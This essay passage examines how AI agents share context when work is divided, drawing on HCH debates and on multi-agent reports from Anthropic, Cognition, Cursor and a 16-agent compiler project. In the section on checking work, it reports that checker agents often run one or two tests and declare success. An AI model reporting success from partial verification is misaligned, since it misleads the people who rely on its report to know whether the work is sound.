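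One of Wentworth's examples is a contract. A business owner knows what she wants and her lawyer knows the law, but neither has the other's knowledge. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a much better one than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing with product designers, who did far better if they could also write the code. For centuries, businesses have had good financial reasons to close this gap, but he doesn't think they have found a general way to do it.

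The owner has trouble briefing the lawyer because she can't tell which facts about her business have legal consequences. She might never mention that she plans to let a cousin sell her products abroad. The eye-surgery patient who boxes has the same difficulty, but the owner and the lawyer can talk for hours, which a worker who only receives a brief can't do. The example doesn't show how much of the gap comes from missing context, because the owner who knows contract law has also spent years studying it.

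An engineer who had worked on many hardware teams wrote in a comment that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but only because they keep explaining things to each other until their understandings overlap. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem is to change the algorithm. A chip problem may disappear once someone realises that the customer's requirements aren't quite what the team thought. He often found himself working on the algorithms, the laser specifications and the requirements all at once. He wasn't the best person for each of these, but the design needed one person who understood them all.

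He was sure that a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time couldn't replace those ten. If it takes three weeks to understand how the parts affect each other, people with one week each would leave before they could do anything useful.

### Colleagues who want the same thing

Wei Dai replied that real firms may be a poor guide to HCH, because their employees have different interests. To explain why firms exist and where they waste effort, economists use models in which people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the waste in the models disappears. An employee may exaggerate her part in a success, but copies of one person would have less reason to.

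Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and weren't competing for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks it is hard to work out who or what caused a success mainly because people lack information, and that prices are useful for the same reason, even among people who share a goal.

Another commenter supported this with a story from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything if they estimated the risk of infection and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance. Although they trusted each other completely, the price saved them a great deal of discussion. Someone deciding whether to visit a friend needed only a number and didn't have to know why each housemate was worried.

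Dai accepted that passing on information takes effort, but asked why that would matter in a tree with unlimited free labour. One answer is that free labour doesn't help if the brief uses up each worker's whole budget. Dai was himself sceptical of HCH, but objected that Wentworth had been too confident.

Rohin Shah added that an organisation that wants a thousand employees to follow an elaborate procedure has to train all of them, whereas a developer can train one model and run it a thousand times. The brief can then leave out anything the workers learn in advance, as with the model that learned to continue from its own fixed-length notes. Wentworth accepted Shah's point and said that if so much depended on it, testing it with people should be a high priority.

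### Start-ups that keep hiring

Another reply was that successful companies keep adding staff. One commenter wrote that the sale value of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator rises roughly in line with their number of employees, and that practically all those worth over $100 million have more than 100 employees. Wentworth thought the causation mostly ran the other way, because valuable companies can afford to hire more people. He remembered Instagram having 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

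Another commenter estimated from a handful of projects that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. A team of 100 would work ten times as fast as one person, so each member would contribute a tenth of what they could alone. If taking in context were the only cause of this loss, it would use up 90% of everyone's time. The company might still want all 100 people, because finishing in a tenth of the time can be worth the extra wages.

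So a company can grow despite enormous overhead. Its employees also have far more context than workers in a tree. They stay for months or years, know what the company sells and can ask a colleague when something is unclear. We can therefore learn little about short briefs from their successes. Their failures are somewhat more informative, since people who misunderstand each other after months together would probably do worse with ten minutes and a page of notes. But, as the first commenter pointed out, large companies may be large because they work on problems that people can divide, which would make them an unusual sample.

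### Subagents that search

AI companies have had to write down what their workers need to know, because a new run of a model starts with only that information. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and sends parts of it to subagents, which search sources in parallel and report back. Anthropic makes the Claude models and charges developers by the token, so it earns more when customers use many agents.

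At first the lead agent could write briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the shortage of car chips in 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. A better brief might read:

> Find the main causes of the 2021 shortage of chips for cars. Use company filings and government reports. Return each cause with a date and a source. Another agent is covering 2025.

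This invented brief is about 30 words long, and it would be no longer if the subagent had to read a thousand filings. The short version failed because of what it left out. Only the brief's last sentence depends on the rest of the project. With 20 subagents, that sentence might need a few hundred words to list what all the others are doing.

Early versions of the lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules to the lead agent's instructions about how many to use. For example, a simple fact needs one agent, and a direct comparison needs two to four.

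On Anthropic's internal test, the system with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the technology companies in the S&P 500, which is easy to divide because each company's board can be looked up separately. But in Anthropic's data, multi-agent systems use nearly four times as many tokens as single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times). On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they make it possible to use enough tokens. The 90.2% gain is therefore weak evidence about the effect of dividing the work, unless the single agent was allowed as many tokens.

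Subagents can save long results in files and send the lead agent only a reference, which avoids losing detail when they report back and gives the lead agent less to read. But the subagents couldn't coordinate with each other while they worked, and the lead agent couldn't redirect them. Anthropic said most programming suited this setup less well than research, because fewer of its parts are independent.

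### A bird and a background that don't match

The day before Anthropic's account appeared, Cognition published the opposite recommendation in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Cognition sells Devin, an AI programmer that at the time worked as a single agent, and the article ends by inviting readers to try it. Yan imagines a request to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. A lead agent asks one subagent to build the moving background and pipes, and another to build a bird that can go up and down. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. A final agent then has to combine them.

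Yan argues that sending both subagents the original request is not enough, because real requests, unlike the two-word "Flappy Bird" example, come out of a long conversation, and the lead agent has usually looked at files before deciding how to split the work. Any of those details could change what a subtask means, so the first rule is to share the full record of what earlier agents did and saw, not just selected messages.

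Even then, the bird and the background may have different visual styles, because a record of past work can't show either subagent what the other is drawing at that moment. Yan's second rule is that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions give bad results. For example, a programmer who writes a function also decides what it does with an empty list, usually without telling anyone.

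Taken literally, the first rule means that each subagent must read everything produced before it. If each subagent produces 20,000 tokens, the fifth starts with 80,000 tokens to read and the eleventh with 200,000, the length at which Anthropic's research system began to cut text off. For most jobs, Yan recommends a single agent that works through the steps in order. For very long jobs, another model can compress the history into key decisions and events, but Yan says this is hard to get right.

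Yan admits that the made-up Flappy Bird example may seem contrived, but the article also gives one from real products. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, more tools had dropped this handover and let one model both decide on the change and make it. Ambiguity may not have been the only reason for the switch, since models had also become better at editing.

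*You Should Build Multi-Agents*, from the competitor Cosine, disputes Yan's argument by citing the company's own multi-agent programmer, which scored 72% on a benchmark of freelance coding jobs. The score shows that dividing the work didn't ruin it, but not that a single agent would have done worse. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, thought the articles from Cognition and Anthropic were both about getting the right context to each agent.

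### Advice in 2026

By January 2026, Anthropic was warning customers against dividing work too readily. *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* reports that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. In Anthropic's tests, several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as one for equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. These warnings are more credible than the 90.2% figure, because they discourage customers from buying tokens from Anthropic. But Anthropic didn't publish the tasks, so outsiders can't check how typical they were.

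Anthropic recommends dividing work by the context each part needs, not by the type of work. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for each choice. Different agents can research the Asian and European markets. They can also build a website's front end and back end separately if a precise specification already defines what the two send each other.

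In one customer-support example, looking up an order might add over 2,000 tokens of purchases and shipping details to a conversation about a technical fault. A subagent can read all this and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter, such as the order's status and date. This works if the main agent knows what to ask for. If the fault comes from an incompatible charger that the customer bought a month earlier, a summary with only the status and date would omit the cause.

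Cognition had changed its position by April. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, says that some divided systems now work, mostly those in which one agent does all the writing and others contribute advice or information. Yan notes that both companies first found a use for subagents that only read, such as those that search the web or a codebase. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Claude Code, its programming tool, where the main agent writes the code and sends subagents to search or investigate separate questions.

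The two companies therefore agree on searching, and on keeping closely connected writing with one agent. They didn't reach this view independently, since Yan had used Claude Code as an example in 2025 and Cognition runs some of Anthropic's models in its products. Neither company completely rules out dividing the writing. When a company moves its software to a new framework, Anthropic suggests giving each agent a separate service and letting it keep that service for many tasks so that it builds up knowledge. If two agents edit the same code, they may make incompatible changes.

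### Choosing how much each agent sees

Cognition's current products use very different briefs for different jobs. Its reviewing agent looks for bugs in code that Devin has written, and Yan reports that it works best when the two share no context beforehand. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. Yan suggests that a fresh agent questions instructions the first one accepted, and that models reason less well after hours of accumulated text. The reviewer can still look up whatever it needs in the code. Devin then decides which complaints to act on, using what it knows about the user's wishes, which the reviewer lacks.

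When a cheaper model gets stuck and consults a stronger one, Cognition has it send a copy of its entire context and ask a broad question, such as what to do next. A weaker model often can't tell which details matter, so it might leave out important ones if it wrote a short brief instead. The stronger model may also notice that the weaker one hasn't opened an important file, in which case it should ask the weaker model to read the file and then consult it again. Cognition's own small model wasn't good enough at judging when to ask, but the method worked well between leading models from different companies.

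Devin can also act as a manager and give parts of a large job to other copies of itself. The managers tended to write overly prescriptive briefs, which did harm when they had little context on the code. They also left out information that only they had seen, as if the other copies already had it. Longer instructions could make the briefs even more prescriptive. If a manager has no information about why an old function exists, it would do better to describe the required result than to list the lines to change.

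Agents that check work need precise instructions too. According to Anthropic, a checker often runs one or two tests and reports success when they pass. Anthropic recommends telling it to run the full set of tests and report every failure, rather than to "make sure it works". The checker doesn't need to know how the program was built, so its instructions can be short even when the program is large.

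Osmani, in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, argues for showing programming agents less, because an agent that sees only the database file writes better database code than one working with the whole program. He also suggests giving the tests to a separate agent, which Anthropic advises against. Both may be right about different programs. The rest of the code is a distraction if the database's inputs and outputs are settled, but if they are still changing, an agent that sees one file can't detect that its work is out of date.

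### Many writers on one program

The largest public experiments did divide the writing. In early 2026, Carlini, of Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents had no manager. Each picked a task, claimed it by creating a small file, and merged its changes with the other agents'. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

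Every session began without context, and the agents spent significant time orienting themselves. Carlini told them to keep extensive notes on the state of the project and to update them often. He also made the tests print only a few lines and put the details in files that an agent could search. He doesn't report what share of each session went to orientation. It can't be inferred from the project's totals of 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, because agents normally reread their context at every step.

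Dividing the work was easy while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having each agent compile most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler he knew worked, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those files, so the agents could look for different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took further tests.

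A person who understood the whole problem had to find this split, which depended on already having a working compiler. The briefs could be small because the tests supplied most of the context, but even good tests didn't keep the parts from interfering with each other, and near the end new features frequently broke existing ones. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the experiment proves capability, not that 16 agents should be the normal team. The slides include an example for students to judge in which two tasks both decide the same unsettled data format.

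Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI agents, ran hundreds of agents on one project, and they wrote over a million lines of code, according to Willison (2026) in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Planners created the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. Later, thousands of agents worked on a web browser for a week. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, says that Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected flaws in the code. Such projects also serve as advertising. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor and OpenAI, whose models wrote the browser, both predict that AI will soon take on entire projects.

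Cursor's agents ran into the kind of conflicts Yan had described. The Decoder reports that in a later version, planners who knew about each other blocked one another with competing edits. Cursor had the agents record decisions in shared design documents, and the code that depended on a decision linked back to it. A worker could then look up the decisions behind its piece without reading the whole project's history. Cursor also tried giving one reviewer the worker's full transcript, another only the result, and a third only the codebase.

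Yan objects that the browser and the compiler have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. The objection comes from a competitor, but it fits Carlini's account, in which most of the effort went into tests and feedback. When no test can reveal a conflict, an agent that discovers something important has to tell the others. Cognition found that its agents didn't do this by default, and Yan still considers it an open problem.
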